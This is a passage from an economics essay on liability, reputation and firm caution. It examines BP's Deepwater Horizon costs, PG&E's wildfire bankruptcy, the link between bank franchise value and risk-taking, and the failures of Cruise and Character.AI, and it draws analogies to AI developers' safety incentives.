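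A year later BP (2016) put the total at $61.6 billion before tax and $44.0 billion after it. The $17.6 billion difference is tax that BP no longer had to pay, so taxpayers bore more than a quarter of the cost. BP said then that it could reliably estimate all the remaining costs. By January 2018 the total had reached about $65 billion, because some of the last claims cost about seven times what BP had expected (Bousso, *BP Deepwater Horizon costs balloon to $65 billion*). In 2025, 15 years after the blowout, BP still paid $1.2 billion towards the settlement.

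The harm is harder to estimate than the payments. The $17.2 billion figure comes from a survey that asked US households how much they would pay to prevent a similar spill (Kiderra, 2017, *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion*). It excludes lost income and the clean-up, on which BP spent about $14 billion. If fishermen, hotels and other businesses lost $20 billion, which is only a guess, the total harm is about $51 billion. BP's cost after tax was roughly $46 billion, or 90% of that. Doubling the guess for lost income would lower the share to about 65%. Under both estimates, BP paid for most of the harm it did to outsiders, almost entirely because the law required it to.

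BP's share price gives the same impression. Its US-traded shares fell from about $60 before the blowout to $27 in late June 2010, when some investors feared bankruptcy, and recovered to $44 by the end of the year. DeSmog's *BP Announces Final Estimate Of Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2016), citing the Washington Post, says BP was worth about $180 billion before the disaster and had lost a third of that by July 2016. That loss of $60 billion is $16 billion more than the spill's after-tax cost of $44 billion, and the collapse in oil prices since 2014 could easily account for the difference. If there was a reputational penalty, these figures can't separate it from the effect of oil prices. Kilby's *bp — Q425 results* (2026) gives BP's value in February 2026 as £70.4 billion, about half its value before the spill, but after 16 years of other good and bad decisions the spill can explain only part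 of that decline.

BP's partners and contractors paid much less.

| Company | Part in the well | Main payments |
|---|---|---|
| BP | Operator and 65% owner | About $65 billion in total |
| Anadarko | 25% owner | $4 billion to BP, $0.16 billion fine |
| MOEX | 10% owner | $1.1 billion to BP, $0.09 billion to governments |
| Transocean | Owner of the rig | $1.4 billion in fines, $0.2 billion to claimants |
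| Halliburton | Supplier of the cement | $1.1 billion to claimants |

The judge assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. But Transocean paid only a few per cent of what BP did, because BP had promised in the drilling contract to cover pollution claims from the well. The US government never sued Halliburton under the Clean Water Act, according to Fortune's *BP settles oil spill related claims with Halliburton Transocean* (2015). Contracts like this concentrate the cost on the company most able to pay, which is good for victims, but the company whose crew watches the well for danger signs then has less reason to watch closely.

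The victims had a very rich company to claim against. Splash247's *BP says final cost of Deepwater Horizon disaster is $61.6bn* notes that BP sold more than $45 billion of assets after 2010, and it went on producing oil while it paid. Smaller companies also drill in the Gulf. If one worth $10 billion had drilled the same well, its owners could have lost at most a fifth of the $51 billion under the same laws. This is the shortfall in Shavell's model of the judgment-proof firm. The company would also have had a strong reason to fight for its $75 million cap.

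### PG&E: claims larger than the company

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) delivers power to about 16 million people in northern and central California. According to Power Magazine, state investigators concluded that its lines sparked 18 wildfires in October 2017, which killed 22 people and destroyed 3,256 buildings. In November 2018, a worn hook broke on a transmission tower that was nearly a century old. The falling line started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E had not sent anyone up that tower to inspect it since at least 2001.

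California law is unusually strict on this kind of damage. Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, a utility must pay for property its equipment destroys even if it was careful, much as under strict liability. It can ask the state regulator to let it recover the money through higher prices, but the regulator may refuse.

In January 2019 PG&E estimated that it might owe more than $30 billion for the fires of 2017 and 2018. It had $1.5 billion in cash and had bought $1.4 billion of wildfire insurance for 2018, according to TribLive. Its market value had been about $35 billion before the October 2017 fires and about $25 billion just before the Camp Fire. On January 14 it announced that it would file for bankruptcy, and its market value fell by half that day, to little more than $4 billion. It filed on January 29.

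Shareholders had thus lost about $31 billion since October 2017, roughly the amount of the expected claims. That leaves little loss to attribute to reputation, as expected when hardly any customers could leave. But this calculation is unreliable when claims exceed the value of the shares. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares were worth, so subtracting the full claims from their losses can make a disgraced company's reputation appear to have improved.

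### What the victims received

PG&E filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court works out how much each creditor gets. The company promised in a notice to investors, PG&E (2019), that electricity and gas would keep flowing, and they did. It left bankruptcy in July 2020 with a plan to pay $25.5 billion for wildfire claims. To raise the money, it sold $9 billion of new shares and borrowed more than $13 billion, and its debt nearly doubled to almost $40 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E emerges from bankruptcy* (2020).

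Insurers, which had already compensated many homeowners and wanted the money back, received $11 billion, and local governments received $1 billion, all in cash. The victims were promised $13.5 billion through the Fire Victim Trust, but only half of it was in cash, paid in instalments until 2022. The other half was 477 million PG&E shares, about 22% of the company.

The share price had to reach about $14 for those shares to be worth $6.75 billion. In mid-2021 it was around $10, which left the trust about $2 billion short. By the end of June 2021, the trust had paid out only $436 million, or 3.2% of the promised total. United Policyholders' *After years of deadly fires PGE again vows to do better* quotes a victim who called this "designed dysfunction". The trust waited for a better price, sold its last shares in December 2023, and ended up with slightly more than $13.5 billion.

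Victims were still not paid in full. By the end of October 2026, the Fire Victim Trust had awarded $19.57 billion to 66,530 eligible people and paid them $13.96 billion, including money it had won from PG&E's contractors. Its final rate was 71.25% of each award, and the last instalment went out that month, almost eight years after the Camp Fire. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, Cathy Yanni, who runs the trust, told victims who had expected full payment that no one gets 100% in bankruptcy. Insurers recovered a smaller fraction of the roughly $20 billion they claimed, but they were paid in 2020.

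Paying in shares made the victims part-owners of the company that had burned down their homes and tied their compensation to its profits. This worked tolerably because PG&E's customers had to stay. An AI developer with several strong rivals could also offer its victims shares, but if a disaster ruined its reputation, customers would leave and the shares would lose value, reducing what the victims could collect.

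PG&E's old shareholders kept about a quarter of the company, worth less than $5 billion. They had lost around $30 billion, equal to three quarters of the roughly $40 billion owed to victims and insurers. That share is larger than one might expect in a bankruptcy because the claims only slightly exceeded the company's value before the fires. If the fires had done $400 billion of damage, the shareholders could have lost at most $5 billion more.

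### Penalties for a company that cannot pay

Any fine on PG&E during the bankruptcy would come out of the same money as compensation for victims. The state regulator imposed a penalty of $1.9 billion, most of it safety spending that PG&E could not charge to customers. The regulator had also planned a $200 million cash fine, but waived it to avoid reducing the money for victims. In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter for the Camp Fire. The criminal fine was about $3.5 million, or some $42,000 per death, and prosecutors charged no managers or employees.

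Earlier penalties had been much heavier relative to the harm. In 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. PG&E's liability for the explosion was $558 million, and regulators added $1.6 billion in penalties, according to GlobalSpec's *PG&E plans Chapter 11 as it eyes possible fire liabilities*. The company paid nearly four times the damages in total, which should have been more than enough to make it careful. It did spend heavily on its gas pipes afterwards, but the old transmission line above Paradise belonged to a different part of the business, where apparently nobody drew the same lesson.

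A court can also order precautions directly, whatever the company is worth. PG&E was still on probation for the pipeline explosion when the Camp Fire broke out. In January 2019 the judge overseeing the probation, William Alsup, proposed that PG&E reinspect its whole grid and remove or trim every tree that could fall on a line, according to KQED. PG&E replied that this could cost as much as $150 billion, and Alsup settled for less. Such orders work only if the judge or regulator knows which precautions are worth their cost, and the company usually knows more about that than they do.

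### Customers who could not leave

Some customers tried to leave PG&E. In 2019 San Francisco offered $2.5 billion for the wires that serve the city, but the company refused to sell. Politicians threatened to break PG&E up or take it over, and the regulator examined the idea. This was the closest PG&E came to facing a reputational threat, since its future profits depend on its licence. But PG&E kept its territory. Somebody has to deliver the electricity, and if the state had taken over, it would also have taken on an ageing grid and the risk of the next fire.

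The threat of more claims did make PG&E act, partly at its customers' expense. In October 2019 it cut off power to some two million people because strong winds might have brought down its lines. Shutting off a line reliably prevents it from starting a fire and costs PG&E little. Households lost the food in their fridges, shops had to close, and people who depended on medical equipment at home were in danger. California's highest court ruled in 2023 that customers could not sue PG&E for such losses. PG&E also did not have to weigh each shutdown against the customers it would lose, as a company with competitors would.

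PG and E later found a less disruptive way to prevent fires. Since 2021 it has set many lines to switch off within a tenth of a second of a fault, such as a branch touching a wire, and it reported about two-thirds fewer fires on those lines in the following year. Little prevented it from trying this before 2017, but the claims seem to have pushed it to look for such precautions. This suggests that the law does deter a company that has just been through a bankruptcy, even if it failed to do so before.

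A 2019 California law created a fund of up to $21 billion, half of it from customers, to help utilities pay for future wildfires, and PG&E has already claimed from it for damages above $1 billion. Victims are more likely to be paid in full than they were in 2020, but PG&E's shareholders have less to lose from the next large fire, unless the regulator decides that the company was careless and makes it repay some of the money.

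## Banks: whether a valuable franchise makes a firm cautious

PG&E neglected its power lines despite having a valuable exclusive territory, but one company's record is not enough to tell whether firms with more to lose are usually more careful. Economists have tested that idea mostly on banks, which publish detailed accounts and whose profits changed a great deal when governments exposed them to competition.

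Banks are also unusually tempted to take risks. They mostly lend out other people's money, so large losses fall on depositors or the government that insures them. Insured depositors have little reason to check how risky their bank is.

### Competition and the value of a bank charter

The United States had insured deposits for about fifty years before serious problems appeared in the early 1980s. Almost 100 US banks a year failed on average in that decade, a fifty-year high. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tried to explain why the problems took so long to appear. Until the 1970s, the law kept banks out of other states, most states restricted new branches, and a federal ceiling limited the interest that banks could pay on deposits. These restrictions made a charter, the licence to run a bank, valuable. Then states relaxed their restrictions, and money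 market funds began to compete for savings. Keeley hypothesised that charters lost value and that banks, with less to lose, took more risk.

An earlier version, Keeley (1988), describes the sample as 85 large bank holding companies (firms that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. Keeley measured franchise value by dividing the market value of a bank's assets by their value in its accounts. If investors value the assets at $520 million and the accounts list them at $500 million, the ratio is 1.04 and the franchise is worth about $20 million. The average ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s.

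Banks with higher ratios had more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. They also paid less interest on large deposits. These deposits exceeded the insurance limit, so depositors had a reason to demand more interest from risky banks. The interest rates are better evidence than the capital result, which is partly arithmetic. Keeley measured capital at market value, so a higher share price raises both capital and the ratio.

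Demsetz and colleagues repeated the test on more than 100 bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994, which together held a little less than half of US banking assets. They measured risk by how much a bank's share price moved from week to week. A bank whose franchise was worth 5% of its assets had about 18% less risk than a similar bank with no franchise value. For an average bank, that would lower the yearly volatility of its shares from 33% to about 27%.

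The safer banks made as many loans as the others, but spread them over more kinds of borrower and held more capital. The difference in capital was modest. By the study's estimates, a franchise worth 5% of assets would raise a typical bank's capital from 6% to about 6.4% of assets. Demsetz and colleagues measured franchise value at the start of each year and risk during the year, so it is less likely that risk was driving franchise value. But investors may also pay more for a bank because they already know it is well run.

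The risk a bank takes also depends on its managers' interests. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997) found that a bank's risk depends on its ownership structure as well as its franchise value. Managers may be more cautious than shareholders because a manager has only one job, while shareholders can spread their money over many companies.

Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, found that the restraining effect weakened in the years up to 2003 even though the average ratio had risen substantially. They suggest that stricter capital rules and more watchful lenders were by then providing some of the restraint. Jones, Miller and Yeager (2011), in *Charter value, Tobin's Q and bank risk*, argue that the ratio is a poor measure of how much franchise value banks have, though it can still rank them. They believe franchise value kept falling and that this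 contributed to the risk-taking behind the 2008 crisis. Their criticism weakens comparisons between decades more than comparisons between banks in the same year.

### When a gamble pays

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, model the choice directly. A bank can make prudent loans, or it can make loans that usually earn more but sometimes ruin it, in which case the regulator takes away its charter. It stays prudent if

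franchise value ≥ expected gain from one period of gambling ÷ probability of ruin.

Suppose a bank earns $100 million a year from prudent lending. At an interest rate of 10%, its future profits are worth $1 billion. A gamble has a 99% chance of adding $8 million to the year's profit and a 1% chance of destroying the bank. It would raise the bank's expected profit for the year to 0.99 × $108 million, or $106.9 million, a gain of $6.9 million. But the 1% chance of losing $1 billion in future profits is an expected loss of $10 million, so the bank declines. The table shows how the choice changes if competition cuts the bank's ordinary profit (amounts in millions of dollars).

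| Ordinary yearly profit | Franchise value | Expected gain from gambling | Expected loss of franchise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 10 | Decline |
| 50 | 500 | 7.4 | 5 | Gamble |
| 5 | 50 | 7.9 | 0.5 | Gamble |

The gamble may be bad for society in all three cases. If the bank's failure costs the deposit insurer $2 billion, the insurer loses $20 million a year on average, but the owners have no reason to consider that loss. If the gamble ruined the bank once in 1,000 years instead of once in 100, the bank that earns $100 million would decline it only if its franchise were worth at least about $7.9 billion.

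Competition also tempts banks to gamble. A gambling bank expects to earn more on each deposit, so it can offer savers higher interest and take customers from prudent rivals. Hellmann and colleagues show that a bank that would only just refuse to gamble with its present deposits would do so if it could also win its rivals' deposits by offering higher interest.

Regulators usually respond by making banks hold more capital, which puts more of the owners' money at risk. But capital is expensive, so the rule also lowers future profits and therefore the value of the franchise. In Hellmann and colleagues' model, if the owners are patient enough, the lost profits outweigh the larger stake and the bank becomes more willing to gamble. They therefore favour combining capital rules with a ceiling on deposit interest, which protects profits by limiting competition.

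Some economists dispute that competition makes banks riskier. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* describes a rival theory by John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló, in which banks with little competition charge more for loans, which pushes borrowers into riskier projects. Newer evidence in *Bank Risk Taking* supports the franchise-value theory, at least in deposit markets. Banks with more power in those markets took less credit risk, and an increase of one standard deviation in that power went with a 7.2% fall in the ratio of risk-weighted assets to core capital. Both theories could be right, since one concerns the market for deposits and the other the market for loans.

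### Gambling near failure

A bank that has already lost its capital has even less reason to be careful. Suppose it owes depositors $1 billion and its assets are worth $950 million. Without taking a risk, its owners get nothing. Now suppose it makes a bet that has a 30% chance of winning $100 million and otherwise loses the same amount. The owners then have a 30% chance of ending up with $50 million, which is worth $15 million on average. The bet itself loses $40 million on average, and the deposit insurer's expected loss rises from $50 million to $105 million.

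US savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, were in this position in the early 1980s. Rising interest rates had cut the value of their old mortgages, and competition had eroded their future profits. According to Demsetz and colleagues, many of them used insured deposits to buy risky corporate bonds and commercial property. Hellmann and colleagues report that the crisis cost an estimated $180 billion, or 3.2% of US economic output.

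Their model rules out this kind of gambling by assuming that the regulator checks every bank after each period and closes any that cannot repay its depositors. Early closure works because it removes the owners' chance of winning back their losses. It requires a regulator that can see the losses in time and is willing to act on them.

### Profitable firms that gambled before 2008

Some of the firms that lost most in the 2008 financial crisis had very valuable franchises. The Swiss bank UBS earned more than 30% a year on the capital in its wealth management business. Within two years it built a large position in credit derivatives, and in 2008 it lost over $50 billion and needed a rescue. Washington Mutual had a profitable business with consumers and small firms, but lost $22 billion on risky mortgages. The insurer AIG had the highest credit rating when it began to guarantee mortgage-backed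 securities in 2005. It lost more than $100 billion in 2008.

*Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2019) uses these cases to motivate a model in which profitability can encourage gambling. A firm with a profitable core business can borrow more, because lenders trust owners who have something to lose. It can then use the money for a much larger gamble. The gain grows with the size of the gamble, but the most the owners can lose from the core business stays the same.

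Suppose a position has a 1% yearly chance of ruining the bank, and each $1 billion of it adds $2 million to expected yearly profit. A bank whose core business is worth $1 billion would face an expected yearly loss of $10 million, so it would need a position of more than $5 billion for the added profit to exceed that loss. If lenders treat the first $500 million of the core business as backing for existing debts and lend $8 for every dollar beyond that, the bank can borrow only $4 billion, so it declines the position. A bank with a core business worth $2 billion would need more than $10 billion, but it can borrow $12 billion, so it takes the position.

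The effect is stronger when lenders lend freely, and when new lenders have the right to be paid before existing ones, who then bear more of the risk. Martynova and colleagues think this helps explain why the crisis hit advanced economies hardest, because credit was plentiful there and regulators had relaxed capital rules.

They reject the simpler explanation that the firms did not know about the danger, citing evidence that mortgage lenders did know and that market prices partly reflected it. This evidence is not conclusive, because the directors of a Swiss bank may not have known what American mortgage lenders knew, and may have misjudged the risk, as Boeing's managers seem to have done with the 737 MAX.

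These positions also show a weakness in the earlier evidence. A position that earns a little in most years and takes a huge loss once in a generation barely moves the share price until the loss occurs, so weekly share prices can make a bank look safe while it is exposed to a disaster.

In *Judging Banks' Risk by the Profits They Report*, Meiselman, Nagel and Purnanandam (2023) compared US banks' return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) before three crises with their share prices on the worst days of each crisis. The crises were the savings and loan crisis, the mortgage crisis of 2007 to 2010, and the regional bank crisis of 2023. If a bank's return had been one standard deviation higher, its shares did about 0.3 standard deviations worse on those days. Heavier borrowing explained part of the difference but left much of it unexplained.

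So high profits had often been compensation for taking on the risk of rare losses. The franchise-value theory could still be right, because such profits are not a secure franchise, and return on equity is a different measure from market value. But an outsider who sees only high profits cannot tell whether the firm has a safe business to protect or has been lucky with a dangerous one.

*Charter value and bank stability before and after the global financial crisis (2019)* found that, before the crisis, higher franchise value went with more risk at very large banks in developed countries, mainly those growing fast. During and after the crisis, higher franchise value went with less risk. One possible reason for the earlier pattern is that investors expected governments to rescue these banks.

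### Expected rescue

A firm that expects a rescue has less to lose from failure. In the earlier example, the bank with a $1 billion franchise had an expected loss of $10 million from gambling. If there is a 50% chance that the government would save the bank and leave the business with its owners, the expected loss falls to $5 million, which is less than the $6.9 million gain from gambling.

In Demsetz and colleagues' data for 1986 to 1994, higher franchise value was linked to lower risk of both kinds, shared with other banks and specific to one bank, by about the same amount. The link to shared risk could have been weaker, because governments are more likely to help when many banks are in trouble at once, while a bank that fails alone may simply close. Owners therefore have less reason to avoid risks that their rivals also take.

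Rescues often protect a firm's lenders but not its owners. AIG's shareholders lost almost everything even though the government saved the company from collapse. But lenders charge less when they expect a rescue, which makes it cheaper for a firm to gamble on a large scale. Jacewitz and Pogach (2011), in *Deposit Rate Advantages at the Largest Banks*, estimated that in 2007 and 2008 the risk premium on uninsured deposits was 0.39 percentage points lower at the largest US banks than at other banks, after controlling for common measures of risk. On $100 billion of deposits, that difference would save a bank $390 million a year.

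### What carries over to AI developers

These studies are about banks and apply to AI developers only by analogy. Banks fund most of their assets with debt, the government insures their depositors, and regulators can close them. An AI developer that raises most of its money by selling shares has less opportunity to gamble with lenders' money, because its new investors share in its losses. The studies also mostly measure ordinary financial risk, so they are weak evidence of how much a valuable franchise would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

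The evidence from banks suggests that a developer would be somewhat more cautious if it earned steady profits from customers who would leave after a serious failure. A higher valuation need not add caution if it depends on staying ahead of rivals. Suppose a three-month delay for testing would cut the chance of a ruinous failure by 0.5 percentage points, but would also cost the developer 1% of its value because a rival would overtake it. Delaying would spare a developer worth $100 billion an expected loss of $500 million but cost it $1 billion. For a developer worth $1 trillion, the figures would be $5 billion and $10 billion. Neither would delay, because the higher valuation increases the benefit and the cost of waiting in the same proportion.

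A high valuation does make a developer more willing to pay for tests that don't delay the release. If such tests gave the same reduction in risk for $1 billion in staff and computers, the larger firm would pay for them and the smaller one would refuse. So even a very valuable developer might spend heavily on testing before its release date and still refuse to postpone it.

A developer that is falling behind and running out of money would be closer to the savings and loan associations. If it expects to fail anyway, releasing a poorly tested model may be its best chance of survival, and its owners lose little if the model does great harm. Investors could stop this by withdrawing their money early, but they might prefer to take the risk too. No regulator routinely closes AI developers before they reach that point, as bank regulators do with banks.

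If governments relied on developers for defence or public services, developers might also expect to be rescued, either with money or with a law that limits victims' claims. If the analogy with banks holds, they would have most reason to expect this when several of them had made the same mistake. That expectation would weaken each developer's incentive to run a safety test that its rivals skip.

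## Cruise and Character.AI: two AI developers that did not survive their failures

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could bar Cruise, a driverless taxi developer that General Motors (GM) controlled, from running its driverless cars in the state, much as a bank regulator can close a bank by taking away its charter. The DMV used that power in October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street, and Cruise never again carried passengers without a driver at the wheel. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, needed no licence. It operated for two years after a mother first sued it over her son's suicide, and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

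### The San Francisco collision

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and drove off. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. It stopped, then began to pull over, as it did after minor collisions to avoid blocking traffic. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had lost track of her.

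Cruise later estimated that, without a software change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. By the 3/n rule, that many miles without such a collision would rule out only rates above about one in 1.7 million miles, so Cruise could not have found the flaw by waiting for it to appear on the road. Someone would have had to think of a person being trapped under the car and test for it.

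### What Cruise left out

Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. At the meetings, staff tried to play the full video without describing what it showed, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise also showed journalists footage that ended before the dragging, and omitted the dragging from its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to deceive.

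The DMV says it heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full footage on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the whole video at their first meeting. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every other state, though no other state had ordered it to.

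The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and Cruise dismissed nine other leaders and about 900 employees, a quarter of its staff, in December. The fines came later and were tiny, about $2.1 million in total. Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a criminal fine of $500,000 after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. All three penalties were for what Cruise had left out of its reports, not for the collision itself.

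### Separating the causes

Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. Investors had valued the company at about $30 billion in 2021. In the last quarter of 2023, its internal estimate of the value of each share fell from $24.27 to $11.80. If the higher figure corresponded to even $20 billion for the whole company, Cruise lost about $10 billion in three months. That is about 1,000 times the harm it did, if $10 million is a fair measure of that harm.

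The collision alone probably accounts for little of that. A human driver had caused it, and the DMV let Cruise keep operating for three weeks afterwards. The dragging was more serious because it showed a flaw in every Cruise car, and Cruise recalled all 950. The dragging might have led to a suspension even if Cruise had described it fully on the first day. But the DMV would then have had one reason to act instead of two, and a company that reports its own fault can more easily persuade a regulator that it has fixed the problem.

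Concealment was also a bad bet, because several agencies were likely to see the footage. Suppose losing its permits would cost a company $10 billion, and a regulator has a 90% chance of discovering a hidden fault. Hiding the fault then has an expected cost of $9 billion. If an honest report leads only to a pause that costs $500 million, the company should report the fault, even if the chance of discovery is only 10%. But if the regulator suspends every company that has a serious accident, honest or not, reporting is certain to cost $10 billion, and the company does better to hide the fault. A regulator that wants companies to report failures therefore has to punish disclosed failures much less than hidden ones.

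The cost of the business explains why the suspension became permanent. GM kept funding Cruise after it lost its permits, adding $850 million in June 2024, and Cruise began driving again in a few cities with safety drivers. GM announced on December 10, 2024 that it would stop funding robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, and Cruise had lost about $2.7 billion in 2023 with hardly any revenue. GM's shares rose by about 3% in after-hours trading on the news.

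Such costs can close a robotaxi company even without a scandal. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, another large developer of driverless cars, in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Cruise might have closed without a scandal too. But the suspension set Cruise back by more than a year while Waymo, its main rival, grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 150,000 in October. The concealment and the lost permits probably made GM unwilling to keep funding Cruise.

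It is harder to say how much real value disappeared. Cruise's $30 billion valuation rested almost entirely on profits that investors hoped it would earn many years later, and GM's shareholders seem to have been glad to stop funding it. But having a great deal to lose on paper did not make Cruise's staff careful with regulators in the first days after the collision.

### Licences as a source of reputational pressure

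The injured woman was not a Cruise passenger, and Armour and colleagues' UK study suggests that customers seldom leave a firm for harming outsiders. Cruise still lost about half its value, because it could not operate without a regulator's trust. The need for a licence can therefore make a firm's reputation matter even when the people it harms are not its customers.

The regulator must find out what happened, and the DMV depended heavily on Cruise and another agency to learn this. The regulator must also be able to enforce its decision, which is harder with chatbots than with cars. A car without a permit is easy to spot on a San Francisco street, but a developer can serve a chatbot from another country, and nobody can suspend a model that people have already downloaded. Revoking a licence also cannot make a firm's owners lose more than the firm is worth.

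Revoking a licence is a blunt penalty for a small harm. It can also lead to more deaths if the company's product would have become safer than what people use instead. A regulator can avoid this by restricting only part of the business. The DMV did this in August 2023, when it made Cruise halve its fleet after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. That warning did not prevent the concealment two months later, but the DMV could still impose a heavier penalty.

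Waymo's case shows how a partial restriction affects a company that is doing well. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026, after several of its cars drove into a closed freeway construction zone and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country, for the second time that year. It kept its city service of more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported that month. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops.

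Waymo could withstand the pause because most of its business continued. Its record also gave officials a reason to let it keep operating. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence about ordinary crashes, which are frequent enough to count, but weaker evidence about correlated failures like the one at the construction zone.

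A closer comparison with Cruise came in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and published its own account. The agency opened an investigation, and Waymo kept its permits. The injuries were much less serious than in the Cruise case, so Waymo's honesty cannot fully explain why it kept them. Still, Waymo had seen what happened to Cruise, and it acted as a company that had learned from it would.

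### Character.AI's founders left before the lawsuits

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, two former Google researchers, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its app lets people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. In 2023 the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026).

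In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long, sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. That August, Google licensed the company's technology, rehired its founders and hired about 30 of its other employees, according to Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion, most of it to buy out shareholders. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October.

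The founders and early investors thus received their money after the harm but before the public had heard of it. The harm from Vioxx took more than five years to detect, and Merck's shareholders at that point still bore the loss. At Character.AI, the people with the largest stakes were able to sell in the eight months between the death and the lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reports that one of three complaints other families filed in September 2025 alleges that the people behind the app "walked away a billion dollars richer".

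The lag arose partly because parents did not know what their children were doing. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), one parent described a son who had panic attacks, lost 20 pounds and cut his arm with a knife in front of his siblings. The family searched for a cause for months and found it only when they looked through his phone, where his conversations left little doubt about which company's chatbots he had been using.

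### The safety changes

After the lawsuits began, Character.AI added pop-up messages that directed users to mental health services, and it gave teenagers a more restricted model. In late 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots and let them make only one-off stories and videos, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report published by Egypt Independent.

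That last step came about 13 months after Garcia's lawsuit, whereas the DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the collision. Customers did little to speed it up. The app still had about 20 million monthly users in late 2025, after a year of very bad publicity. Many of them probably never thought they were at risk, and people who have spent months talking to a character cannot move it to a rival app.

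The pressure on Character.AI came instead from a court, public officials and Disney. A federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go forward in May 2025, including claims against Google. US senators and state attorneys general opened inquiries. In September 2025, Disney told Character.AI to stop using its characters without permission and complained that the chatbots were damaging Disney's reputation. The company's changes suggest that this pressure worked, but slowly, and after several of the alleged injuries had happened.

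### What made the company fail

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Adams gave the company's costs and revenue in a court declaration, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays from Koebler's reporting. The table converts these figures to monthly amounts where necessary.

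| | Millions of dollars per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Subscriptions, best month ever | 2.8 |
| All revenue, best month ever | 5.3 |

Even if every month of 2026 had matched the best month in its history, the company would have lost about $4 million a month on computing and salaries alone. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, even after it had cut staff, introduced advertising and switched from building its own models to adapting free ones. Koebler reports that the company said its legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

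So the company could have run out of money without the lawsuits, though they may have affected when it did and whether anyone would rescue it. Most AI developers lose money and survive by raising more, and Koebler points out that this ability separates Character.AI from its larger competitors. An investor in 2026 would have been buying into a company with unknown liabilities, no founders, and a main product it had just closed to teenagers. Many employees also left because they doubted that the company would last. A reputational penalty can do its damage by cutting off new funding, but the public figures are not enough to separate that effect from ordinary doubts about the business.

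### The bankruptcy sale and the families

Character.AI reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million. According to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, it owed more than $50 million and listed more than 200 creditors. Disney opened the bidding with $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Knapp (2026), in *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets*, reports that Disney had hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, a month before the bid. Anand had joined Character.AI in 2025 partly to improve its reputation for safety.

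A newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million for the app in November (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder, and it named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs won the December 1 auction with a bid worth more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash portion was $24.7 million (The News International, 2026, *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business...*).

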